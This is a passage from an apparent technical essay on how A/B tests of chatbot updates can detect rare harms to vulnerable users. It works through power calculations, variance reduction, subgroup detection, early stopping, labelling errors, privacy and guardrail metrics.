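*Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) found the same pattern in simulations of tests for whether two variables are related. When the number of rare events was fixed, adding ordinary observations did not raise the power, which stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 for two standard correlation tests and between 0.8 and 0.9 for two more flexible ones. With 500 rare events, every test had a power of 1. A bigger A/B test therefore helps only because it contains more rare events.

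A longer test can help in the same way if new people keep entering a crisis. When events arrive at a steady rate, a four-week test needs half as many users as a two-week test. But the longer test also keeps more people on a possibly harmful model for longer.

### How large real tests are

Test sizes vary widely, even for products with many users. Dmitriev (2016) reported that each version tested on Microsoft's search engine Bing reached between 100,000 and millions of users, and sometimes tens of millions. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, put the average at about 20 million users per test, usually over one week. *AgentA/B* (2025) describes a test of a new filter panel on Amazon's shopping site with 2 million users in total. These tests were all on websites, which people use differently from a chatbot.

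The few published test sizes for AI assistants vary more widely. In Alibaba's Qwen app, *What to Edit Next* (2026) tested ways of suggesting image edits for 14 days, with 5% of traffic and millions of users in each arm. A test that size could easily detect the rise in harmful replies in the invented example, if the company counted them. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports an early rollout stage for an assistant that can pass users to human staff, with 1,328 users in one arm and 1,346 in the other. If 0.15% of users were vulnerable, each arm would contain about two vulnerable people. The test was still large enough to show that the share of replies offering to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, because such offers were common and the change was large.

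*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) comes closest to a published test of a rare event in a chatbot, though the event was positive. The researchers compared language models by how often users clicked a "Love" reaction, which happened after 0.1% of prompts with the old model. With a million prompts in each arm, they could detect relative increases of 28% and 9.7%. The smaller increase was only about 2.1 standard errors from zero, so another test of the same size would have had only slightly more than an even chance of detecting it. This calculation treats every prompt as independent, so it understates the uncertainty if enthusiastic users click the reaction repeatedly. Harmful replies in the invented test, counted per user, are about seven times rarer than the old model's 0.1%.

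OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many users its A/B tests include, though it has called the tests relatively small. A test with 100,000 users per arm would detect the harm in the invented example about one time in eight, even with perfect labels and grading.

A small test that finds a significant harm will usually exaggerate it, which statisticians call the winner's curse. With 150 vulnerable users per arm, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so an observed rise is significant only if it is about 7 points or more, which is more than twice the true rise of 3 points. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) found signs of the winner's curse when they repeated tests of popular web design changes. Their eight tests had a median of 2.4 million users. All eight estimated effects were much smaller than earlier claims, and only two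 were significant in the expected direction. They thought many of the earlier estimates probably came from tests with less than 50% power.

Even these large tests had too little statistical power to detect changes in purchases and revenue within a practical time, so the researchers relied on more frequent actions, such as clicks. They designed the tests to detect relative changes of 0.3% to 2.2%, much smaller than the one-third increase in harmful replies. Companies look for such small changes because they add up to a lot of money, but few people would insist that a safety test detect a 1% rise in harmful replies.

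A chatbot the size of ChatGPT has enough users for this test. Two arms of 1.22 million users each would include about 0.2% of its weekly users. About 55 additional people would get a harmful reply during the test, compared with 54,000 every two weeks after a full launch. Claude has an estimated 18 to 30 million users, so the same test would need 8% to 14% of them.

Commercial incentives can favour smaller tests, though. Azevedo and colleagues analysed about 1,500 Bing experiments and concluded that the average one was unnecessarily large. Most of the gains came from a few big successes, which a small test can find, so they recommended testing more ideas on fewer users each. This makes sense for finding profitable features, but a company that tested model updates this way would be less likely to notice a rare harm in any one of them.

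### When the outcome is suicide

A harmful reply matters mainly because of what may follow, so a test might try to measure deaths directly. Xu, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality in the United States, 2024*, reported 48,824 suicides in 2024, an age-adjusted rate of 13.7 per 100,000 people. At 14 per 100,000 a year, about 5.4 people in a million die by suicide every two weeks.

To detect a 10% rise, a two-week test would need about 1,650 suicides in the old arm alone. The whole United States has about 1,870 in that time. Each arm would need roughly 300 million users, and the two together would take in half of ChatGPT's weekly users. A year-long test would still need about 12 million users per arm. These figures assume that chatbot users die by suicide at the same rate as the American population, which may be wrong, since their ages and countries differ.

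With a million users per arm, the company would expect five or six deaths in the old arm over two weeks. If the update doubled the death rate, there would be about 11 expected deaths in the new arm, and the test would miss this increase about three times in four.

This also assumes that the company learns of every death. When a user dies, their messages stop, but the same happens when a user loses interest. Official records would arrive too late for a launch decision, even if the company could link them to accounts. Final annual figures usually appear 11 months after the year ends, according to *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026). Its provisional count for 2025 was 48,789 suicides, based on records received by May 2026.

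### What a company can conclude when it finds nothing

An underpowered test can still be useful if the company reads the confidence interval instead of stopping at "no significant difference". The interval contains the effects that fit the data reasonably well. In the early test of an assistant with about 1,300 users per arm, the share of users who solved their own problem rose by 5.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to +12. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* therefore treats the result as only directional.

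Suppose the company in the invented example uses 100,000 users per arm, and by luck 14 of the 150 vulnerable users in each arm get a harmful reply. The observed difference is zero, but its 95% interval runs from minus 6.6 to plus 6.6 percentage points. The test therefore can't rule out that the update raised the rate from about 9% to 16%, and the true rise of 3 points is well inside the interval.

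Now suppose there are a million users per arm, and 135 vulnerable users in each arm get a harmful reply. The interval narrows to about 2 points in either direction. This would be good evidence against a 3-point rise, but a 2-point rise would still be possible. If a chatbot had 1.2 billion users, 1.8 million of them vulnerable, a rise at the upper end of the interval would mean that about 37,000 more people get a harmful reply every two weeks.

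If an event never occurs at all, the usual standard error is zero and the formula for the interval breaks down. The rule of three gives an upper limit instead. If the true rate is $q$, the probability that none of $n$ independent users has the event is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $q$ gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about minus 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have performed a series of operations without a complication. It describes the rule as accurate enough for more than 30 cases. After 100 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 3%.

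If none of the 100,000 users of a new model dies by suicide during a two-week test, the suicide rate over those two weeks could still be as high as 3 per 100,000, more than five times the ordinary rate. Zero deaths is also the most likely result if the update has no effect, since the company would expect only about half a death in a group that size. This upper limit covers only deaths the company can detect. If it detects half of them, the limit doubles to $6/n$ for a group of $n$ users.

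The rule also gives an upper limit on the total rate with the update, including events that would have happened with the old model, rather than comparing the arms. This makes little difference for an event that almost never happens otherwise, such as a model giving a particular dangerous instruction. To show with 95% confidence that such an event affects fewer than one user in a million, the company needs to see no cases among 3 million users.

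### Why past data help little with rare events

Large companies often reduce the number of users a test needs by using data from before it began. The standard method is Controlled Experiments Using Pre-Experiment Data (CUPED), which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2013. Before a test, both arms use the same model, so any difference between them must be due to chance, which *From Augmentation to Decomposition* (2023) calls "pure noise". If people in the arm that gets the new model already used the chatbot more often before the test, some of their higher use during it is probably due to chance too, and the company can subtract it.

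Let $\bar{X}_{\text{new}}$ be the new arm's average on some earlier measure, and $\bar{X}$ the average over everyone. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) gives the adjusted mean and its smallest possible variance, here written in terms of the correlation $\rho$ between the earlier measure and the outcome:

$$\tilde{Y}_{\text{new}} = \bar{Y}_{\text{new}} - \theta\,(\bar{X}_{\text{new}} - \bar{X})$$

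$$\operatorname{var}(\tilde{Y}_{\text{new}}) = \operatorname{var}(\bar{Y}_{\text{new}})\,(1 - \rho^2)$$

The company sets $\theta$ to the covariance of the two averages divided by the variance of the earlier one. If the number of days people use the chatbot correlates at 0.7 with the number in the previous two weeks, the variance falls by 49%, so the test needs about half as many users.

When an event is rare, even excellent past data remove little of the variance. Suppose the company knows exactly who is vulnerable and uses that label as its earlier measure. About nine in ten vulnerable users still don't get a harmful reply, so the label's correlation with harmful replies is only about 0.3, and the variance falls by about 11%. That reduces the users needed per arm from 1.22 million to 1.09 million, the same saving as before. Knowing who recently had a harmful reply would help even less.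 If one in ten of those people gets another during the test, the correlation is about 0.1 and the saving is 1%.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the percentage by which CUPED reduces variance can't exceed the highest risk predicted for any user from the earlier data. If no user has a predicted risk of suicide above 1% over the next two weeks, CUPED can lower the required 300 million users per arm by at most 3 million.

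Some users also have no useful history. A person may open an account during a crisis, and someone who used the chatbot for homework last month may never have mentioned their health. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) notes that many experiments lack earlier data or have data unrelated to the outcome, and that very skewed metrics can need huge samples even after a large reduction in variance. The paper combines CUPED with trimmed means, which discard the most extreme values before averaging. This can work well for revenue, where a few big spenders create most of the noise. But trimming a count of rare harmful replies could remove the cases the company is looking for.

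Newer methods also use data from the test itself, as long as the update cannot have affected that data. *From Augmentation to Decomposition* reports much larger reductions in variance this way. For example, if the company knows which users an update doesn't affect, any difference between the arms among those users is due to chance, and the company can also subtract that difference. This could remove most of the noise that made 174 million users necessary for average satisfaction, but it would remove almost none for harmful replies, because nearly all of that noise comes from the vulnerable users themselves.

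## Finding the harmed group when nobody has labelled it

Comparing only the vulnerable users in each arm is a much more sensitive test of their satisfaction, but the company first has to know who they are. Its records usually include a user's country, device and perhaps age band, but not whether the user is in crisis. One option is to compare the arms within every group the records define and check whether any group does worse with the update.

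### Comparing the arms segment by segment

Analysts call these groups segments, and large companies examine them routinely. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (Xie, Chen and Shi, 2018) describes an experiment at Snap, the maker of Snapchat, in which a metric fell. A breakdown of users traced the decline to the people who viewed the most snaps, and engineers then found a performance problem that appeared when the app had many snaps to load. Xie, Chen and Shi also warn that internet companies record so many user characteristics that they can form millions of groups, some of which will seem to react badly by chance. In a simulation with 30 subgroups and no real effect in any of them, testing each one at the 5% level flagged three.

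Suppose a company divides its users into 40 segments and checks 5 metrics in each, for a total of 200 tests. If the update changed nothing, about 10 tests would still be significant at the 5% level, and about half of those would point towards harm.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each result must now be significant at the 0.025% level. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. The threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.66 standard errors, and the number of users needed for 80% power grows by a factor of

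$$\frac{(3.66 + 0.84)^2}{(1.96 + 0.84)^2} \approx 2.6$$

If the comparison of vulnerable users were one of 200 comparisons in the invented test with perfect labels, the company would need 2.8 million users per arm instead of 1.09 million. With a million per arm, the test's power would drop from 76% to 16%.

Choosing a few comparisons in advance requires far fewer users. With three tests, the corrected threshold is 2.39 standard errors, and the company needs a third more users than for a single test. Clinical trials have to name their subgroups beforehand for this reason. But Wager and Athey (2015) point out in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* that such rules make it hard to discover a strong effect that nobody expected.

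Xie and colleagues preferred to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all the results that the analyst flags. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It starts from each test's p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no effect. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, chooses a tolerable false discovery rate $q$, and finds the largest $k$ for which

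$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q$$

The analyst then flags the first $k$ results. With 200 tests and $q$ at 5%, a lone small p-value has to be 0.025% or lower, as under Bonferroni, but the fortieth smallest only has to be 1% or lower. The procedure therefore helps most when an update has many real effects, and helps little when the only effect is harm to one small group. If the update also had 39 other effects that were easy to detect, such as higher use in many countries, the power to detect the harm in the million-user test would be about 54% instead of 16%. However, the 5% applies to the whole list, so two of 40 flagged results might be false, and both could be among the few that suggest harm.

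Snap used the procedure and found that a new layout had very different effects in English-speaking countries than in others. It later worked out that the layout favoured content in other languages and suppressed good content in English. The analysis looked for countries where the effect differed from the average, not specifically for harm, so it could also flag a country that benefited less than average. The procedure's guarantee also holds only if the tests are independent or related in a particular way, and metrics from the same users often move together. *Treatment Effect Detection with Controlled FDR under Dependence for Large-Scale Experiments* (2021) adapts the approach to metrics that depend on one another.

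The main problem with routine segments is that they scatter the vulnerable users, and no correction solves that. If the 1,500 in each arm were spread evenly over 40 equal segments, each segment would contain 37 or 38 of them and about one of the 45 additional harmful replies. Even at the ordinary 5% level, the company would have only about a 6% chance of detecting a significant rise in any given segment. Segmenting helps when the segments at least roughly match vulnerability. Age might do that to some extent, but phone model probably won't.

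### Letting an algorithm choose the groups

A causal forest searches for groups in which an update has unusual effects, without a list of segments drawn up by hand. In the version that Wager and Athey call "honest", it works like this:

1. Take a random sample of users from both arms and divide it into two halves.
2. In the first half, try many ways of splitting users by their recorded characteristics, such as whether the account is less than a month old. Keep a split that makes the estimated effects on its two sides very different.
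3. Split the resulting groups again in the same way until they are small. This produces a tree, and the final groups are its leaves.
4. Sort the users from the second half into the leaves. In each leaf, subtract the mean outcome with the old model from the mean outcome with the new one.
5. Grow many such trees from different random samples. A user's estimated effect is the average of the estimates from the leaves that the user falls into.

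Using separate halves guards against the winner's curse, because the users who determine the splits don't also supply the estimates. Wager and Athey proved that, under certain conditions, the estimates from honest forests have valid confidence intervals. But each half has less data. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) left honesty out of its main simulations, partly because it needs large samples and partly because forests without it had done better in an earlier simulated trial.

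A forest's estimates are hard to check because nobody can observe the effect of an update on an individual. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) applied several reasonable methods to one dataset and got very different estimates of how much the effect varied between people. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) warns that a model's average prediction for a group may not match the difference between the arms in that group. If a forest's estimates suggest that a group is being harmed, the company should therefore compare the arms directly within that group, ideally with new users.

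The search for a harmed group is limited by the available data, not by computing power. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework and Its Applications* (2025) describes a system at Snap that estimates how effects vary across users in experiments on hundreds of millions of people. Snap uses it to show people more relevant ads. But an algorithm can only split users by characteristics recorded in its data. If those are weakly related to vulnerability, even the subgroup that best isolates vulnerable users will be mostly other people.

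Suppose a forest produced a leaf with 20,000 users per arm, including 500 of the 1,500 vulnerable users. This would be impressive, since vulnerable users would be 17 times as concentrated there as in the whole arm. If the update lowered satisfaction by 10 points among vulnerable users and did not affect anyone else's, satisfaction in the leaf would fall by 0.25 points, which is half a standard error. The company would detect this drop about 7% of the time, compared with 4% for the whole arm. For harmful replies, the leaf would be worse than the whole arm, with power of about 31% instead of 72%, because it would contain only a third of the cases.

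### Stopping a test early

If an update is doing harm, the company will want to end the test early. But it can't check for significance at the usual 5% threshold every few days, because each look is another chance for a false alarm. With five equally spaced looks at an update that changes nothing, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14%.

Early-stopping tests use stricter thresholds to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The O'Brien-Fleming method, common in clinical trials, sets a very high threshold at first and lowers it as data accumulate. In a test for harm only, with one interim check halfway through, the threshold at that check is 2.37 standard errors, compared with 1.64 for a single test at the end. Sequential tests suit websites better because they allow continuous monitoring. Many of them track the ratio of how well the data fit a harmful effect to how well they fit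 no effect, and end the experiment when it passes a limit.

Companies and trial investigators usually apply these rules to all participants together. Adam and colleagues simulated what happens when the treatment harms only a minority. Their trial had 2,000 participants and one check at the halfway point. The treatment had no effect on 90% of people and harmed the other 10%, by as much as one standard deviation of the outcome. Even with harm that strong, the O'Brien-Fleming test stopped fewer than 20% of the trials, because the harm was averaged with the results of the 90% who were unaffected. If the harmed group made up 0.15% of participants instead, the halfway check would need about 4.4 million participants, rather than 1,000, to stop the same share of trials.

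Their remedy is CLASH, short for Causal Latent Analysis for Stopping Heterogeneously. At each check, it first uses a causal forest or a similar method to estimate the effect $\hat{\tau}_i$ on people like participant $i$, with a standard error $\hat{\sigma}_i$. Here a higher outcome is worse, so a positive effect is a harm. It then turns the estimate into a weight:

$$w_i = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\delta - \hat{\tau}_i}{\hat{\sigma}_i}\right)$$

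- $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
- $\delta$ is a small positive number, which the experimenter can set to the smallest harm worth detecting.

The weight is roughly the probability that the treatment harms this participant. If $\delta$ is 0.1, someone with an estimated harm of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.98. Someone with an estimated benefit of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.1 gets 0.02.

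In its second stage, CLASH gives these weights to an ordinary stopping test, which now compares weighted means:

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{new}} w_i Y_i}{\sum_{\text{new}} w_i} - \frac{\sum_{\text{old}} w_i Y_i}{\sum_{\text{old}} w_i}$$

The method gives very little weight to people who are probably unharmed, so they no longer dilute the result. It leaves out each participant's own outcome when it estimates the treatment's effect on that person. Otherwise someone who did badly by chance could get a high weight, and the test would count bad luck as harm. If the treatment harms no group, the weights and the probability of stopping the experiment both shrink towards zero in large samples.

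In the main simulations, with 4,000 participants and three checks, CLASH stopped harmful trials more often than tests on all participants together. When the harm was large, it did as well as a test in which the harmed group was known in advance. It didn't stop harmless trials more often than the alternatives did.

Adam and colleagues also applied CLASH to data from a technology company's 2022 A/B test of a software update on 500,000 people. The outcome was a confidential measure of bad user experience. The update made the experience much worse in one of eight regions, slightly worse in three and better in two. With checks after every 20,000 participants, a standard stopping test on everyone would have ended the experiment after 60,000. CLASH would have ended it after 40,000, the same as a test that looked only at the worst-affected region. When the researchers shuffled the order of the participants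 1,000 times, CLASH stopped at the same check as the single-region test 62.6% of the time.

This is good evidence that CLASH can protect a sizeable minority that the records describe well, but people in a crisis are a much harder case. The minorities in the main simulations made up at least 12.5% of participants, about 83 times the share of vulnerable users in the invented chatbot test, and the real harm followed a region that the company had recorded. Among the first 40,000 participants in the invented test, about 60 would be vulnerable. With harmful-reply rates of 9% and 12%, the company would expect about three harmful replies to these users in the old arm and four in the new one.

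Adam and colleagues acknowledged that CLASH can miss harm in very small samples, such as 200 participants, when a check includes only 10 to 20 people from the harmed group. It can also perform poorly with a very large number of characteristics, such as 500, and a chatbot company could easily derive that many from past conversations. The researchers recommend choosing a smaller set before running the method, but the company needs some idea of whom the update might harm to choose well.

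Instead of running a separate comparison for every group, a newer sequential test by Cho, Dwivedi and Kallus (2026), in *GAAVI*, combines the evidence from all kinds of users into one running statistic. It gives more weight to users for whom the estimated effect is large and precise. They tried it on the French job-seekers' experiment that Kallus had used to study the fraction harmed. Testing eight groups separately with a Bonferroni correction failed to detect an effect, apparently because some groups mixed people with different responses, while the new test usually detected one within 10,000 observations. But it tests the hypothesis that no group has any effect, good or bad, which an update that pleased most users would quickly disprove. The proofs also assume that the outcome varies at least a little among every kind of user, and harmful replies hardly vary outside the vulnerable group.

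### Inequality and quantiles

LinkedIn has looked for uneven effects without naming any groups. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, compared the arms by how unequally a metric, such as the number of visits, was distributed among users. They used the Atkinson index, which economists developed for incomes:

$$A_{\varepsilon} = 1 - \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i}$$

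Here $x_i$ is the metric for user $i$, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the company dislikes inequality. If every user has the same value, the index is zero.

Suppose ten people each visit a site once a day, and a new feature doubles their total to 20 daily visits. If everyone now visits twice, the index stays at zero. If four people average 4.25 visits and the other six only 0.5, the index rises to 0.22 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. A manager with this $\varepsilon$ would accept 22% fewer visits in exchange for an equal distribution. To find a manager's $\varepsilon$, LinkedIn asked people how many visits they would give up to make the distribution more even.

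LinkedIn computed the index for thousands of experiments. Every month, a team met the people responsible for the experiments with the largest effects on inequality, and often learned that these effects were unintended. Some changes looked neutral on average but had affected certain users. One of these, an attempt to promote a feature, had increased inequality, and the company eventually cancelled it.

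This index would mostly measure the wrong thing for a chatbot, because a person who is losing touch with reality may talk to it for hours. Suppose some people in a crisis had rarely used the chatbot, and an update drew them into long conversations. Usage would become more equal, which LinkedIn's process would count as an improvement. The index is also insensitive to small groups. If every user had 10 sessions and an update halved that number for 0.15% of them, the index would rise by only 0.00013. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a user got a harmful reply, the index depends only on the average, so it adds no information beyond it.

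Quantile effects compare the arms at chosen points in the distribution, such as the 90th percentile. *Large-Scale Online Experimentation with Quantile Metrics* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary websites that both load in half a second on average. One loads every page in half a second. The other loads 90% of pages instantly but takes five seconds to load the rest, so it feels slow. This difference would be visible at the 95th percentile but not in the average. At Snap, Wang and Zhang (2020) extended the method in *CONQ* from a few chosen percentiles to a continuous range.

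People in a crisis are too few to move the usual percentiles. Even if they had the lowest 0.15% of scores on some measure of wellbeing, making their scores worse would leave the 10th and even the 1st percentile unchanged. The company would have to look at about the lowest thousandth of users, and Liu and colleagues noted that one quantity needed for the standard error can already be volatile at the 90th percentile, where observations are sparse. They also showed that treating page loads by the same person as independent raises a nominal false alarm rate of 5% to 61%. A chatbot company that compared messages rather than users could make the same mistake. Quantiles are no use for yes-or-no outcomes, because every quantile is either yes or no.

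### How errors in labelling affect a test

If the records don't show who is vulnerable, the company can try to infer it from what people write. Suppose software reads the messages of a million users and looks for the 0.07% who, by OpenAI's estimate, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It misses nobody, and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else:

| | Shows signs | Doesn't show signs |
|---|---|---|
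| Flagged | 700 | 9,993 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 989,307 |

Of the 10,693 people the software flags, only 700 (about 6.5%) show the signs. For half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.07% of other users. In practice it will also miss some people who show the signs.

These false alarms would be a serious problem if the company used the flags to contact people or restrict their accounts. They matter less in an A/B test, where the company only needs a group in which vulnerable users are much more common than usual. Let precision be the share of flagged users who are vulnerable, and recall the share of vulnerable users whom the software flags. If it assigns flags before the test, and falsely flagged users don't react to the update, the number of users needed per arm is approximately

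$$n \approx \frac{n_{\text{perfect labels}}}{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

Wrongly flagged users dilute the measured effect, and missed users make the flagged group smaller. If the vulnerable group were 0.15% of users, 13% of the people flagged by software with the same error rates would actually be vulnerable. To detect a drop in the vulnerable group's satisfaction from 50% to 40%, the company would then need about 2 million users per arm, compared with 260,000 with perfect labels and 174 million with no labels. If the software also missed half the vulnerable users, the company would need about 7 million per arm.

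#### Reports from users

A company could also rely on users to report bad experiences. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a test for groups that file more reports than their share of the population would predict. The test runs repeatedly as reports arrive and corrects for the number of groups. On real data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, it found groups that researchers already knew to be at higher risk, using a fraction of the data behind the original discoveries.

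A group that files more reports than its size predicts may be harmed more often, or may just report more of its harms. If it files 1.75 times as many reports as its size predicts, and its ratio of reports to actual harms is at most 1.25 times the average, then it experiences harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. For a chatbot, underreporting is more worrying, because someone whose delusion the chatbot has just confirmed may be delighted with the reply and not report it. A group that experiences harm three times as often as average, but has only 30% of the average ratio of reports to harms, would file 10% fewer reports than its size predicts. The method also requires knowing which group each person belongs to, so it can't find vulnerable users whom the company has no way to recognise.

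### When the update changes who gets a label

Labels from before the test can't depend on which model a user later gets, so random assignment balances them between the arms. But the model can affect labels based on messages sent during the test. For example, a warmer model may lead people to confide more, and the software would then flag more of them.

Suppose it flags 1,500 users per million with the old model and 2,100 with the update, and the number of flagged users who get a harmful reply rises from 135 to 189. The rate among flagged users is 9% in both arms, so a company that looks only at this rate will conclude that nothing has changed, even though 54 more users per million got a harmful reply.

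The same figures fit two explanations. The update may have left the quality of replies unchanged but led 600 more people to raise dangerous subjects, 9% of whom got a harmful reply. Or it may have increased the rate of harmful replies from 9% to 12% among the 1,500 people who would have raised dangerous subjects with either model, which makes 180 harmful replies. The remaining 9 would then have gone to the 600 additional people, who had milder problems and a much lower risk. In that case, including the additional people would keep the overall rate at 9% and hide the increase in the original group's risk.

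The comparison fails because the two flagged groups are no longer alike. *Zero to Hero* explains that when web companies analyse only the users who reach a changed feature, they must compare those users with the ones in the other arm who would have reached it too. That is easy if the change can't affect who reaches the feature. A chatbot company would need to know which users of the old model would have confided in the new one, and nobody can observe that.

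*Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) describes the same problem for any metric that divides one quantity by another. Such ratios are easy to interpret if the update can't change the denominator. If it can, the analyst should also study the numerator and denominator separately. In the example, the number of flagged users differs by 600, about ten standard errors, so if the company had checked this number first, it would have known not to trust the rate.

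A company can keep the comparison fair in two main ways, and it can use both. It can analyse only the people it had flagged before the test, or it can divide the number of harmful replies in each arm by the number of people randomly assigned to that arm, whether flagged or not.

| Measure | Why it is a fair comparison | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies among people flagged before the test | The update can't affect the label | New accounts, people whose crisis began during the test and people who had not mentioned it |
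| Harmful replies per assigned user | Chance alone decides who is in the denominator | Whether a rise came from worse replies or from more people confiding; people who never mention a crisis |
| Flagged users per assigned user | Chance alone decides who is in the denominator | Whether the update caused more crises or revealed more of them |

Labels assigned before the test can miss many vulnerable users. If the company had flagged only 40% of them, it could compare 600 per arm instead of 1,500, and the test's power would fall from 76% to 40%. If an update pushed previously healthy people into a crisis, much of the harm would occur outside the labelled group.

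Counting per assigned user includes these people. In the example, the rise from 135 to 189 is three standard errors, so the company would very probably notice it. It would still need to read some of the conversations to find out what had happened, which could affect its decision. More people confiding in a chatbot may be good if it usually guides them to help. The software may also have missed harmful replies from the old model, in which case part of the rise would reflect better detection. The count depends on how accurately replies are graded, and that accuracy must be the same for both models.

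### What privacy rules out

A list of users who are probably suicidal could seriously harm them if it leaked or reached an employer. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to process health data only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent. Asking for consent would change the group, because people who agree to be labelled may differ from those who refuse, and paranoid users seem especially likely to refuse. Labelling users before the test also requires the company to keep either their old conversations or the conclusions it drew from them. If users delete their chats, or the company deletes them after a short time, there may be nothing to label.

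Counts per assigned user need less personal data. Software can grade each conversation, add one to the arm's total the first time a user gets a harmful reply, and discard the details when the test ends. The company can also add random noise to each total before analysts see it. This technique, called differential privacy, ensures that the result reveals very little about whether any one person was counted. With a common setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people in each arm. In the invented test, where the totals are about 135 and 180, this lowers the power only from 72% to 71%.

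The same protection reduces precision much more when the totals are split into 40 segments. Each segment would average three or four harmful replies per arm, and the noise would increase the variance of each comparison by about half. Without the noise, a count of one in a small segment could identify a person to anyone who already knew their country, device and age.

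## Guardrail metrics and harms that users reward

Counting harmful replies per assigned user gives a company a fair comparison without a list of vulnerable people. The count protects users only if a bad result can stop the release, which companies usually ensure by making the metric a guardrail. How well a guardrail protects users depends on the kind of test the company runs and how much worsening it tolerates.

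### What a guardrail test has to prove

Let $\delta$ be the update's average effect on a metric for which higher is better, and let $m$ be the non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that the company has decided to tolerate. Three tests are in common use:

| Test | Hypothesis that the data must refute | Conclusion if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | $\delta \le 0$ | The update improves the metric |
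| Inferiority | $\delta \ge 0$ | The update makes the metric worse |
| Non-inferiority | $\delta \le -m$ | Any worsening is smaller than the margin |

A company that uses an inferiority test releases an update unless the data show harm, so a small experiment lets nearly every update through. With a non-inferiority test, the company releases the update only if the data rule out a worsening as large as the margin, so a small experiment blocks nearly every update.

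In the invented example, 135 people per million get a harmful reply with the old model and 180 with the update. Suppose the company sets a margin of 45 more people per million, equal to the increase that the update causes. The tests below are one-sided at the 5% level, so their threshold is 1.64 standard errors and they have slightly more power than the two-sided tests used so far.

| Users per arm | Harmful update passes the inferiority test | Harmful update passes the non-inferiority test | Harmless update passes the non-inferiority test |
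|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 80% | 5% | 22% |
| 1 million | 19% | 5% | 86% |
| 2 million | 3% | 5% | 99% |

With 100,000 users per arm, the inferiority test misses the harm 80% of the time. The non-inferiority test blocks the harmful update 95% of the time regardless of the number of users, but with few users it also blocks most harmless updates.

*PEETS* (2026), a paper on recommending add-on products to ticket buyers, reports a real failure of this kind. The researchers decided beforehand to accept a rise in cancellations of at most 0.10 percentage points, and ran the test for 14 days with about 20,400 users a day in each arm. The new system did not meet this criterion because the confidence interval extended beyond the margin. The test could not rule out a larger rise, but this result alone doesn't show that one occurred.

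### Spotify's decision rule

A company with many metrics also needs a rule for combining them. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the one that the music-streaming company Spotify uses. It recommends releasing a change only if all of these are true:

- At least one success metric is significantly better.
- Every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test.
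- No success, guardrail or deterioration metric is significantly worse. Deterioration metrics are additional ones, such as the share of users with a crash, that get only an inferiority test.
- No quality metric reveals a fault in the experiment itself, such as arms of the wrong relative size.

Analysts who run many tests usually make each one stricter to limit false positives. Spotify's rule requires this for success metrics, because one false positive is enough to satisfy the first condition. With five success metrics, each is tested at a significance level of 1% instead of 5%. Guardrails don't need this correction, because a change must pass all of them. If a change worsens one guardrail by its full margin, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and adding more guardrails can't make its release more likely.

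Adding guardrails does make it harder for a good change to pass. If each of $G$ independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing when nothing has got worse, all of them pass with probability $0.8^G$. That is 33% for five guardrails and less than 11% for ten. To keep the chance of wrongly blocking a good change below $\beta$, Schultzberg and colleagues proved that it is enough to give each test a power of

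$$1 - \frac{\beta}{G+1}$$

The extra 1 accounts for the success metrics. With ten guardrails and a $\beta$ of 20%, each test needs a power of about 98%, which takes 2.3 times as many users as a power of 80%. The deterioration and quality tests require a further adjustment, but Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, a shorter account of the same work, calls it negligible at the usual settings. In simulations with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, the full rule recommended a good change 26% of the time without any corrections and 86% with them.

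A guardrail metric can pass its non-inferiority test and still be significantly worse. If the margin is 1 percentage point and the metric falls by half a point with a standard error of 0.1 points, the fall is significantly greater than zero and significantly smaller than the margin. Spotify's rule would then block the release. Schultzberg and colleagues regard the additional test for deterioration as protection against unnecessarily large margins.

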